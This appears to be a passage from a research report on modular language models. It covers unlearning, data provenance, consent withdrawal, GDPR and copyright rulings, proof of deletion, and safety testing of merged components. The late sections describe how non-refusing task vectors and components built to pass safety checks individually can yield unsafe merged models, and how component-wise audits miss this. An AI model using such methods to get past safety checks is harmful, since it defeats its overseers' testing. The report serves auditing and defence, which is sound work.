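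To predict the next token, the program looks up the stored passages most similar to the current one. The tokens that followed those passages give a second prediction, $P_{k\text{NN}}$, which the program mixes with the model's own:

$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) P_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the model alone gives a drug's name a probability of 0.02, and the stored passages give it 0.60. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined probability is 0.31. If a patient withdraws, the operator deletes the entries made from her letters, and the program uses the next most similar passages instead. No parameter was trained on her letters, so the removal is exact and takes effect at once. The operator can also see which stored passages contributed to a prediction.

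On clinical notes, the datastore reduced SILO's perplexity from 19.0 to 6.6. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text without permissive licences, scored 13.1. Across eight kinds of text, SILO's average fell from 19.0 to 12.0, close to Pythia's 11.3. The comparison favours SILO somewhat, because each datastore contained text of the same kind as the test, and Pythia also improves when it has a datastore.

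The design requires a lot of storage. A datastore can hold a billion vectors of 2,048 numbers each, which take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per number before compression. A more serious problem for the hospital is that the stored tokens are the text of its letters. If the institute runs the model, it has to hold those letters or query the hospital's computers for every prediction. A datastore therefore suits a hospital that runs the model for its own staff better than one that contributes to a public model.

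*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes MUNKEY, an image classifier designed to let an operator remove single records that it was trained on. A fixed encoder gives each training image a vector called a key. During training, the model also learns a second vector for each image, meant to hold details specific to that image. To classify a new image, the program finds the closest keys and uses their learned vectors together with the new image. To forget a training image, the operator deletes its key and learned vector.

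This takes almost no time, while the other methods took between 23 and 313 seconds on a collection of about 10,000 skin images. Laguna and colleagues deleted 10% of the training images and compared the resulting model with one retrained without those images. Its accuracy on new images was 81.1%, compared with 81.3% for the retrained model. The two models differed by an average of 1.27 points across four measures, one of which was an attack that guesses which images a model was trained on. The best rival method differed from its own retrained version by 2.93 points.

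Deleting a key does not change the main network, which trained on every image, including the deleted ones. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that the design encourages separation but does not strictly guarantee it. Patients who withdraw from a clinical study, their example of people who might need such a method, would get fast but approximate removal.

SILO and MUNKEY require the operator to know which records belong to the person who is leaving. Developers often lose this information when they clean text, convert it into tokens and pack it into large files. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents software that keeps a list of authors for each record through all these steps. Xue tested it on 219,555 Chinese Wikipedia pages with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 pages, one contributor had worked on 99. A developer who knew only that this person's work was somewhere in the sample would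 have had to discard all 10,000 pages, 101 times as many as necessary.

Keeping lists of who wrote what slowed the work by 1.3% to 4.0% with one common data-processing tool. Developers have to start the lists before they process the text, because the software cannot work out authorship afterwards. The source must also record its authors. Hospital letters name the doctor who wrote them, but acting on a patient's withdrawal requires a list of the people the letters describe.

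Finding the records does not remove them from a finished model. Xue fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the Wikipedia pages, then applied a standard approximate unlearning method to individual contributors' records. When given part of each answer it was supposed to forget, the model could reconstruct 76% of them before unlearning and between 50% and 88% afterwards, depending on the contributor. Xue ran each test only once, and stronger settings might have removed more. But Wikipedia contributors often write about the same facts, so the model may have learned an answer from several people's pages.

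### Retraining only the hospital's component

Accurate records are more useful when the hospital can retrain a separate component. Suppose it trained a FlexOlmo expert on 50 billion tokens from 10 million letters, and a patient with five letters withdraws. If the institute never tuned the router, the hospital can remove her letters exactly:

1. The institute switches the hospital's component off.
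2. The hospital finds the patient's five letters and any passages about her in other people's letters, such as her sister's family history, and takes them out of the training set.
3. It recalculates the router's starting values from the remaining letters, then trains the expert and its router rows again, starting from the public model. It cannot start from the old expert, which has already learned from her letters.
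4. The institute installs the new component and deletes the old one.

The newspaper and the code host do not have to do anything, because their components never depended on the hospital's letters. The hospital has to repeat its training on 50 billion tokens, but the institute does not have to repeat the public model's training on a trillion tokens. Retraining the hospital's component to remove five letters out of 10 million would again take one processor at least 77 days, and it would take that long whether one patient had withdrawn or 5,000. The hospital therefore has a strong reason to collect requests and retrain at intervals. If patients want their letters out of use immediately, it can switch off its component until it retrains.

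The hospital could also use SISA within its own contribution. If it divided its patients among ten adapters, keeping each patient's letters together, it would have to retrain only one adapter for each withdrawal, using a tenth of the letters. But each adapter would train on few cases of any rare disease, much as SISA's models had too few examples of each object in ImageNet. Running ten adapters at once could also cause the interference that makes merged adapters perform poorly.

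The removal is exact only if the hospital repeats every step that involved the patient's letters. If it chose its training settings by comparing results on the full set, it has to choose them again without her letters. If it used the old component to write practice letters, it has to discard those too. A second hospital that treated her would have to retrain its own component. And if the base model had trained on a local news page about her accident, that page would still influence the base model after both hospitals had finished.

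## Withdrawing consent after a component has been released

When a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can retrain its component without her letters, and the institute can install the new version. By then, other developers may have downloaded the old version, merged it into their own models or trained on its answers. Premise 3, on removal, can therefore be true of the institute's model while her letters still influence models the institute does not know about.

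### Hosted services and downloaded copies

If the institute keeps the weights on its own servers and users only send prompts, it can switch the component off everywhere within minutes. Deleting the component takes longer, because the institute also has to find the backups and test copies.

Removing the hospital's expert also requires clearing some stored results. Chat services commonly save the vectors that the attention layers computed for a long prompt, so that the next question about the same document takes less computation. The hospital's expert added its output to the running sum that later attention layers read, so these saved vectors depend on the hospital's letters even though FlexOlmo's attention weights do not.

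| What still depends on the letters | If the institute kept the weights | If the institute published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | It can switch off the component on all its servers | It can do this only on its own servers |
| Saved vectors and answers | It can delete its own, but users may have kept answers | Many more are on other people's computers |
| Merged models | It can rebuild its own from the stored components | It has to ask every developer who used the component |
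| Models trained on the answers | It can retrain its own, but outsiders may have trained on answers they saved | Outsiders can keep producing new answers to train on |

Nobody can recall a file once it has been published. The newspaper could license its component for a year and sue a company that kept using it after that, but the file would still work, and the newspaper would have to find out who was using it. *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (Moody, 2026) points out that European copyright rules assume a few large platforms where rights holders can intervene, whereas millions of people can now run open models on their own computers.

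A contributor could avoid this by running its component on its own servers instead of handing it over. This would be slow with FlexOlmo, because the model may need the hospital's expert in each of its 32 layers for every token. If each exchange between the institute and the hospital took 10 milliseconds, a token would take at least 0.32 seconds and a 500-token answer about 160 seconds. Self-hosting would be much easier with a design such as Modular Pluralism, in which the models exchange only finished text. The hospital could then withdraw by turning off its server, although copies of earlier answers would remain.

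### Comparing the model before and after

Removing a person's data can reveal it. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of ten patients, which is 50. One of them withdraws, and the hospital publishes the average for the other nine, which is 48. Anyone who has both figures can work out that she is 10 × 50 − 9 × 48 = 68 years old, though neither figure alone reveals her age.

Simple models leak in the same way. Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from a record's vector $x$ by computing $\theta \cdot x$. If $\theta$ are the parameters fitted with the patient's record and $\theta'$ those fitted without it, then

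$$M(\theta - \theta') = (y - \theta' \cdot x)\,x$$

where $M$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over all the records, including hers. The right-hand side is her record multiplied by a single number. Someone who can estimate $M$ from similar data can therefore recover the record apart from its scale. Martin Bertran and others showed in 2024 that such reconstructions can be almost perfect.

This is harder with large language models, but still possible. In 2025, Xiaoyu Wu and others tried to extract removed text by using a language model from before the removal together with one fully retrained without the text. Using both models doubled the success rate in some cases. Exact unlearning guarantees that the new model contains no trace of the data, but it does not protect against someone who kept the old model.

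If a hospital withdraws its whole component from a modular model, anyone with the old version already has that component and learns little by comparing it with the new version. The risk is greater when a single patient withdraws, because the difference between the hospital's old and new components can reveal information about her letters. Collecting requests from many patients before retraining makes it harder to single out one of them.

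Differential privacy also helps, provided the hospital draws new random noise when it retrains. If it reused the old noise, subtracting one training run's first update from the other's would cancel the noise and leave the contribution of her letters. A hosted service can reduce the risk further by retiring the old version before it offers the new one, though users may have saved some of the old model's answers.

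### What the GDPR requires

European and American decisions on deleting or restricting models have mostly concerned models trained in the ordinary way. Any account of what a separate component would have changed is therefore inferred from those decisions, and no authority has confirmed it.

Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so it was lawful for the hospital to train on the patient's letters while it had her consent. Article 17 gives her the right to have her personal data erased if the hospital has no other legal basis for using them. The hospital will usually have to keep the letters as medical records, but it must remove them from the training set.

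Whether it must also retrain the component depends on whether the parameters still count as personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board took the view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract those data from its parameters or by querying it. If the component fails this test, storing and running it are further uses of her data, and the hospital needs a legal basis for them. If it passes, the GDPR no longer covers the component, and she cannot use the right to erasure to remove whatever influence her letters still have. The law therefore requires less than premise 3 does.

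A hospital component might well fail the test. Training FlexOlmo's mathematics expert exposed about 1.5% of its documents. At that rate, a component trained on 10 million letters would expose 150,000 of them, although the rate for letters could be quite different.

The hospital must normally tell the patient within a month what it has done about her request, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex. That may leave enough time to retrain the component. If the institute has published the old component, Article 17 also requires reasonable steps, given the cost and the available technology, to inform other organisations using the data. These organisations have duties of their own. But the GDPR does not cover a person who runs the model for purely personal purposes.

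Opinion 28/2024 also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* sets out its three scenarios. If the developer keeps using the model, an authority can fine the developer or order it to delete data. If another organisation uses the model, that organisation must check how the developer got the data. If the developer has made the model anonymous, later use can be lawful despite the unlawful training. An authority can also act without a request from the people concerned, though Velli (2024) notes that erasing data from a model may be technically complex.

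The authority's possible orders range from a temporary restriction to deletion of the whole model. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed* (2024), the authority must consider whether such an order is proportionate, including whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

An authority would probably be much more willing to order deletion if the unlawful data had been used only in a separate component. It might hesitate to order the deletion of an entire model because of one hospital's letters, especially if retraining took weeks and cost millions, but it could order the deletion of one component without affecting the newspaper or the code host. Separation also weakens the developer's defence, because a developer who can remove the data cheaply can hardly argue that removal would be disproportionate. If the base was also trained on the unlawful data,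 deleting the component would not be enough.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete models as part of settlements. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled in 2021 after the FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from young children without their parents' permission.

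Everalbum had combined its users' photos with public collections of faces. If it had trained a separate component on the users' photos, the FTC could have ordered it to delete only that component. The agency might still have wanted more, since Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, described the deletion it actually ordered as making the company give up the fruits of its deception. Losing one component is a much smaller penalty than losing the product, and a company that expected nothing worse might risk deceiving its users. A regulator could also impose a fine to deter such conduct.

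These orders concern data that companies obtained wrongly. A contributor who agreed to the training and later changes their mind has no such claim against the institute unless the contract or another law provides one.

### Whether the weights are a copy

Under copyright law, storing the model may count as copying the newspaper's articles if the weights contain the text of those articles. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results on this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

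In the Munich case, GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court decided on 11 November that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found that an exception for text and data mining covers copying texts to prepare training data, but not the training itself. The court considered it irrelevant that a model stores lyrics as probabilities, and saw no need to settle exactly how memorisation works. A case summary by HLC reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany.

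According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests output filters, licences or retraining future versions. A filter alone does not seem enough to comply with an order against storage, because the lyrics would still be in the parameters.

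In the London case, Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images. On 4 November, the High Court found that the model was not an "infringing copy". *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes a passage in which the judge found that the final weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's photographs. Copying the photographs during development did not make the model an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, so the court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

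The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls the decisions directly contradictory. The evidence explains some of the difference, since the Munich court had lyrics the model had produced on request, while the London judge found no stored pictures. But the courts also disagree about the law. Frosio (2025), in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, argues that the Munich court misunderstood machine learning and wrongly treated memorisation as reproduction.

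The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, whose model generates music. The case concerned six well-known songs, which Suno had copied from YouTube by getting round its technical protection. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of a British journalists' union, reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works in a compressed, inexact form. GEMA's side had entered some prompts more than 100 times. The court still held Suno responsible for the results because the prompts gave only the lyrics and a musical style, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that Suno must stop storing the songs as parameters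 and stop offering that model in Germany.

A separate component would probably have made both German orders easier to obey. If Suno had learned the six songs only through one component, it could have deleted that component or left it out of the configuration it offers in Germany. OpenAI would have found this harder, because lyrics also appear on fan sites, in reviews and in forum posts, and a component for licensed lyrics would not have kept those copies out of the base model.

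Separate components could also make such cases easier to prove. A component trained several times on one archive may memorise more of it than a large mixed model does, and the records would identify the archive's owner. The London court that ruled against Getty found no copy in Stability AI's model weights, so it had none to order removed, and a separate component would not have changed that. But the finding depended on what those particular weights contained, and the court would find it harder to reach the same conclusion about a component that could reproduce the newspaper's articles.

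The law may still change. The decision against OpenAI was under appeal when the court ruled against Suno, and the Suno decision was not final either. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) describes Getty's attempt to persuade the Court of Appeal that Stability AI is liable.

In the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. One of the court's advisers published his advice on 3 November 2026 in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). He considers the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the articles. He still discusses those questions, but warns that some of his views are provisional. The court does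 not have to follow his advice.

The Advocate General mainly discusses retrieval, where a chatbot fetches articles while it answers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his view that this can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. A datastore like SILO's makes the newspaper's articles easy to remove, but it stores the text itself, so the institute would be unwise to treat easy removal as a substitute for a licence.

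### Proof of removal

*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports a warning from Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy, a site on music and technology policy, that a company's promise to leave songs out of future training does not prove that their influence has been removed from its existing model. Castle has started the Machine Unlearning Research Hub, a collection of research that musicians can use to check such claims. Houghton advises musicians never to give up permission or payment in advance in return for a promise of later deletion.

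This is good advice for ordinary models, but it is too pessimistic for an isolated component that only the institute holds, because the institute can delete it. The musician still needs evidence of the deletion.

The institute could start with a signed list of everything in its running model. For each file, the list would give a hash, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. When the hospital leaves, the institute signs a new list without the hospital's component. It can record every change in a log whose entries are linked:

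$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function, and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous entry's hash. If the institute rewrites an old entry, all later hashes change, and a contributor who kept one of them can detect the rewrite.

A signed list does not show which files a server actually uses, but some processors can provide evidence of this through attestation. A secure part of the chip computes hashes of the software and files that the server has loaded, and signs them with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The hospital can then check that the server answering its questions has loaded the components on the new list. This evidence covers only that server at that time, so it cannot show that the institute has no backup, that no other server is running the old model, or that nobody downloaded the component last year.

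The hospital could also send test prompts. Suppose the institute secretly answers 1% of requests with the old component, and the hospital can always recognise those answers. With 100 prompts, the hospital would have a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of detecting this. With 300 prompts, the probability would be about 95%. Real tests would be less reliable, since the model may have learned similar facts from other sources.

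Removing one patient's letters is harder to prove, because the hospital still has a component afterwards. The hospital can show a training log that omits her letters, but Anvith Thudi and others pointed out in 2022 that a developer can sometimes find other training examples that produce almost the same updates, and use them to write a plausible log of training that never happened. An auditor would have to watch the retraining, repeat it or rely on attestation from the computers that did it, and would still need to check that the new training set contained no copies of her letters under another name.

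TrustErase, the method that switches between fixed matrices $C_k$ inside an image classifier's adapter, has an audit built in. The developer hides the chosen matrix by splitting it into two factors, $C_k = C_{1,k}C_{2,k}$, and publishing only the products $B' = BC_{1,k}$ and $A' = C_{2,k}A$. An authority that holds the private matrices $A$ and $B$ can recover the hidden one:

$$\hat{C}_k = B^{\dagger} B' A' A^{\dagger}$$

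The matrices $B^{\dagger}$ and $A^{\dagger}$ undo the multiplication by $B$ and $A$. If the result is close enough to the registered $C_k$, the authority certifies the adapter. Hendrix and colleagues allow a difference of 0.01, while rounding causes errors of only about one part in a million.

The audit can confirm that the developer published the adapter with the right setting, but not that the forgotten pictures have no influence, because those pictures helped train $A$ and $B$. Anyone with those two matrices and a different $C_k$ could restore the forgotten class.

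The developer also has to decide before training what the model may later have to forget, and the method can make it forget groups of pictures but not any single picture on request. It would therefore not help a patient whose withdrawal nobody foresaw. The audit also depends on an honest authority. Hendrix and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs could let outsiders check the result without seeing the private matrices, but they have not built this.

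## Whether checks on components tell us about the whole model

An auditor who has confirmed which components a server is running still has to find out how they behave together. Premise 4 is that tests of the components show how the combined model will behave. If that is true, each component would need testing only once, no matter how many configurations later included it.

### Measuring interaction

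Let $f(S)$ be a measured property of the model when the set of components $S$ is on, such as the percentage of test prompts that it answers harmfully, and let $f(\varnothing)$ be the result for the base alone. Adding component A to the base changes the result by $f(A) - f(\varnothing)$, and adding B changes it by $f(B) - f(\varnothing)$. If these effects simply added up, the model with both components would score $f(\varnothing)$ plus the two changes. The interaction is the difference between its actual score and that sum:

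$$I(A,B) = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

Suppose the base model answers 2% of the prompts harmfully. The rate is 3% with either the hospital's component or the code host's added alone, and 10% with both. If their separate effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 4%, so the interaction is 10 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 6 percentage points. An institute that tests each component separately and accepts any with a rate of up to 5% would accept both without learning that the rate is 10% when they are combined.

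Detecting an interaction takes more prompts than testing one component, because the chance errors of four measurements combine. If each configuration in this example answered its own random sample of 100 prompts, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4 points, so a result of 6 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts each, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

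A large interaction does not always indicate a problem. On BAR's safety scores, the interaction between the safety expert and the other three experts is 94.0 − 94.6 − 74.9 + 51.3 = −24.2 points. Much of this is overlap, because the experts shared some training data and a score of 94 leaves little room for improvement.

### Gains that no single expert showed

Combining components can also improve performance. Shi and colleagues found two groups of tests on which every expert trained on closed data scored below the public model, but the combined model scored above it.

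| Tests | Public model | Best closed-data expert alone | FlexOlmo, router not adjusted | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| Five tests with written answers | 58.8 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 59.8 |

An institute that ran each expert alone would have rejected all seven for these tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to synergy among the experts, but to measure an interaction they would also need scores for the public expert paired with each closed-data expert, which their comparison lacks. An expert running alone has no frozen public expert to supply general knowledge, and the news expert scored only 46.5 on the multiple-choice tests. Some of the combined model's advantage may come from having the public expert back. Tests of a component are more informative when it is attached to the base, as it will be in use.

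The gain on written answers also depends on the optional router adjustment, which breaks isolation. Without the adjustment, the combined model scored 5.6 points below the public model. In the smaller test with three closed-data experts, the unadjusted model scored 58.6 on the same group, almost level with the public model. Adding four more experts seems to have lowered its score by about five points, although the smaller test had only 100 questions per subtask instead of 1,000. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge, the unadjusted model's score rose from 28.4 with three experts to 34.0 with seven. Neither change could have been predicted by testing only the three-expert model.

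Merged models can also outperform the models they were made from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged chat models with the versions that existed before developers trained them to follow instructions and behave well. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 scored 31.5% before that training and 29.1% after it, but one merged model scored 33.0%. That model was also much less overconfident than the chat model. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the chat model.

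### Switching on all the modules at once

GRAM gives the best evidence that components can run together with little interference. Roland and colleagues compared its modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp with LoRA adapters for the same subjects. With all four modules switched on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as it had with the virology module alone, but adding all four adapters together made the model worse at both virology and general text.

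GRAM never ran all its modules at once during training, but its core robustness setting prepared the core to run alongside modules. In the test on children's stories, when this setting was zero, the core's compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on. With the setting between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. When a module always ran during training, the core came to depend on it, and the core's ratio fell to 0.79 with every module off. The developer therefore gives up a little of the core's best performance to make its performance more predictable.

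Contributors who want isolation cannot copy this method directly. If the newspaper trained its component with the hospital's switched on, the hospital's data would influence the newspaper's parameters. The newspaper could instead train its component alongside others trained on public text, much as data owners in FlexOlmo train theirs alongside the public expert.

Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM's modules combine better than the adapters. In a separate comparison, GRAM gave similar results whether its modules were small networks or adapters, which suggests that the training matters more than the type of module. Good prediction of virology text and of Lisp code also does not show how well the model would do on a task that needs both.

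### Safety after merging

Studies disagree on whether merging models weakens, preserves or improves safety. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers merged. In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that popular merging methods pass on a component model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise (*Model merging and safety alignment*).

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models by adding each of two task vectors to three chat models, using four merging methods at five strengths. One vector came from training on mathematics and the other from a model altered to stop refusing requests. To compare the effects of these choices, they counted each merged model's harmful answers to the same 400 prompts.

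| Chat model | Before merging | With the mathematics vector | With the non-refusing vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Mistral | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

The range for Mistral covers both vectors, which had nearly the same effect. A harmless skill thus made the model with the weakest safety training worse, while the other two seemed to improve. Ma and colleagues found that most of this improvement came from how their scoring programs treated requests for copyrighted text. The four merging methods' results differed by at most 3.5 points.

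The method matters more when several task vectors compete. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two safety components from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They merged the two with equal weights.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
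|---|---|---|---|
| Grading component alone | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal component alone | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

DARE-TIES randomly discards some of each component's changes before applying TIES. Random guessing would grade 25% of the prompts correctly, and by that standard every merge lost the ability to grade harm, though it kept most of the refusals. An institute that tested only refusals would have concluded that both safety components had survived.

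The two task vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they did not cancel each other out. Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in size, since the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer. It came from training on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the grading vector. When they cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the model merged with DARE-TIES graded 20.0% of the prompts correctly but refused only 29.2% of the harmful requests. Models merged with the other methods still graded no more than 10.5% correctly.

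Some of this loss may come from the merge weights rather than from interaction between the components. Merging with equal weights halves the grading component's changes, and half of those changes might be too little for grading even without the refusal component. To find out, the team would have to add the grading vector alone to the base model at half strength. They leave varying the weights to future work.

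Many of the studies that report better safety merge a model with one that is already safe. *SafeMERGE* (2025) repairs chat models that have become less safe after training on mathematics or medical questions, by merging safer weights into selected layers only. It reports that a repaired Llama 3.1 model gave fewer harmful answers than even the original chat model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) also reduces the loss of safety, by merging a specialised model with the version from before its specialist training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) makes medical and financial models safer by adding the weight changes produced by safety training.

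These results are compatible with Hammoud and colleagues' warning. Merging tends to make a model more like the models it is merged with, so it usually becomes safer if they are safe and less safe if they are not. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier merged chat models with earlier versions of the same models. The merged models produced more toxic text than the chat models, though none was less safe than the earlier version.

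Two papers with the main title *Mix Data or Merge Models?* compared merging models with training one model on all the data. The first (Aakanksha, 2024) reported that merging improved safety by up to 10% and general performance by up to 8% across six languages, though some merging methods did not give consistent gains. The second (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Its own merging method performed 2% to 5% better than mixing. It also found that unhelpful extreme weight changes accumulated as the number of merged models rose from three to twelve, so a good result with three contributors may not hold with many more.

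*Merge to Learn* (2024) found that training safety separately and then merging it in made models much more willing to answer harmless requests than retraining did, while they still refused harmful ones. BAR's separate safety expert had the opposite effect on harmless requests. This may be because merging changes the shared weights, whereas BAR adds an extra expert.

The conclusion can also depend on the choice of test. In Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's merges, toxicity rose but scores on questions about hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Those questions measure a model's knowledge, so they can easily miss a change in what it will write. Ma and colleagues found that models with similar results on fixed prompts could differ greatly when testers adapted their prompts to each model. The weakness these prompts exposed was often already present in the chat model before merging. In *When Safe Models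 Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built components that each passed safety checks but produced an unsafe model when merged.

A contributor's safety certificate is therefore most useful for rejecting a component that is unsafe when combined with the base model. An institute still needs to test the finished combination, with the same merging method and weights it will use in practice.

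### Counting the configurations

With $n$ optional components, a model has $2^n$ configurations. FlexOlmo's seven closed-data experts give 128, and 20 components would give 1,048,576. At one hour per configuration, testing all 128 one after another would take just over five days, and testing the larger set about 120 years.

The number of pairs grows much more slowly. Twenty components form $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs. To measure every pair's interaction with the base, the institute would test the base, the 20 single components and the 190 pairs, or 211 configurations. At an hour each, this would take about nine days.

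Merging adds more configurations, because each component can have different strengths. If the institute could include each of three components at any of five strengths or leave it out, it would have $6^3 = 216$ configurations instead of eight. A different merging method would require another 216 tests.

Some measurements take less work than full tests and can help to decide which combinations to test first. Song and Zheng describe the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between two models' weights. A high barrier suggests that the models will merge badly. But loss is an average over a lot of text, so a low barrier would not rule out a rare harmful answer. Ma and colleagues compare a component's weight changes with the part of the base model's weights that supports refusals. This comparison distinguished the mathematics vector from vectors made by one known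 way of removing refusals, but it would miss other causes of harm. Ma and colleagues recommend using it to set priorities and then running full tests.

### When fewer tests are enough

The simplest solution is to allow only configurations that have passed a test. The institute might approve a clinical model, a programming model and ten others, and set its servers to load only those. It would then need to test 12 configurations, however many others were possible. This is less flexible, because a clinic that wants an unapproved combination has to wait for it to be tested. If a contributor withdraws, the configurations without its component may also be untested, though the institute can test likely replacements in advance. The restriction applies only to the institute's own servers, so people who download the components can still combine them in other ways.

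Another approach is to assume that interactions involve only a few components at a time. If no group of three or more interacted, tests of single components and pairs would be enough to calculate every other result. For three components, the calculation is

$$f(ABC) = f(AB) + f(AC) + f(BC) - f(A) - f(B) - f(C) + f(\varnothing)$$

If each test has a standard error of half a point, the calculated result for three components has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is acceptable for many purposes. For 20 components, the formula multiplies the base's result by 171 and each single component's result by −18. This raises the standard error to about 95 points, which makes the calculation useless. The institute would therefore have to test large configurations directly, even if the assumption is correct.

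Finding failures can take far fewer tests than predicting exact scores. Suppose the institute tests eight configurations of its 20 components. Every component is off in the first test and on in four of the other seven, with a different set of four tests for each component. There are 35 such sets, which is enough for 20 components. Any two sets of four out of seven tests overlap, so each pair of components runs together at least once. Because the sets differ, each component also runs at least once without the other. Both are off in the first test, so the eight tests cover all four on-off combinations of every pair.

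Software engineers use such schemes because many faults appear when only one or two conditions are met. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo reported in 2004 that combinations of at most two conditions triggered 93% of the failures in a NASA database system, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for the components of language models. A harmful answer is also easier to miss than a crash, since it may appear in only one response in a thousand. And when ten other components are switched on, one of them might hide the problem. For example, a safety component could refuse the prompts that would reveal it.

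Many experts could interact to influence one answer even if the model runs only a few at a time. If FlexOlmo ran two experts per token, each layer would directly combine at most two experts' outputs for that token. But the next layer might choose a different pair, and attention moves information between tokens.

A more ambitious approach comes from software verification, where engineers write a contract for each module that lists the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. If each module's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the modules that receive its output, the engineers can prove some properties of the whole program from separate proofs about its modules.

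It is hard to write a useful contract for an expert inside a neural network. The institute might prove that the hospital's expert never adds more than a certain amount to the running sum, but later layers can magnify the change. If each of the 31 layers after the first could magnify a change by up to 1.5 times, the limit after the last layer would be about 290,000 times the original one. The expert could meet such a contract while the model still gave almost any answer. A limit on the size of a vector also does not show whether the resulting text is harmful.

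Contracts work better for properties that do not depend on what the text means. The proof that deleting an isolated component is exact covers all 524,288 configurations that lack the hospital's component, so the institute does not have to test any of them. A filter outside the model can also enforce the same rule in every configuration, such as blocking any answer that contains a patient number, but it would miss an answer that identifies the patient by describing her.

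### What switching a component off can reveal

Separate components make controlled experiments much easier, though the whole model still needs testing. To find out how the newspaper's archive affects an ordinary model, the institute would have to train a second model without it. With a modular design, an auditor can ask the same questions with the newspaper's component on and off, changing nothing else. Because a model's answers involve chance, the auditor should repeat each question or compare the probabilities of particular answers.

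The auditor can also examine a component's effects in more detail than a single score gives. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a GRAM module raised the loss mainly on a few specialised words in each sentence. When they gradually raised one module's strength from zero to one, performance on its subject returned to the level of an ordinary model, while performance on general text did not change. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a harmful behaviour grows with a component's strength.

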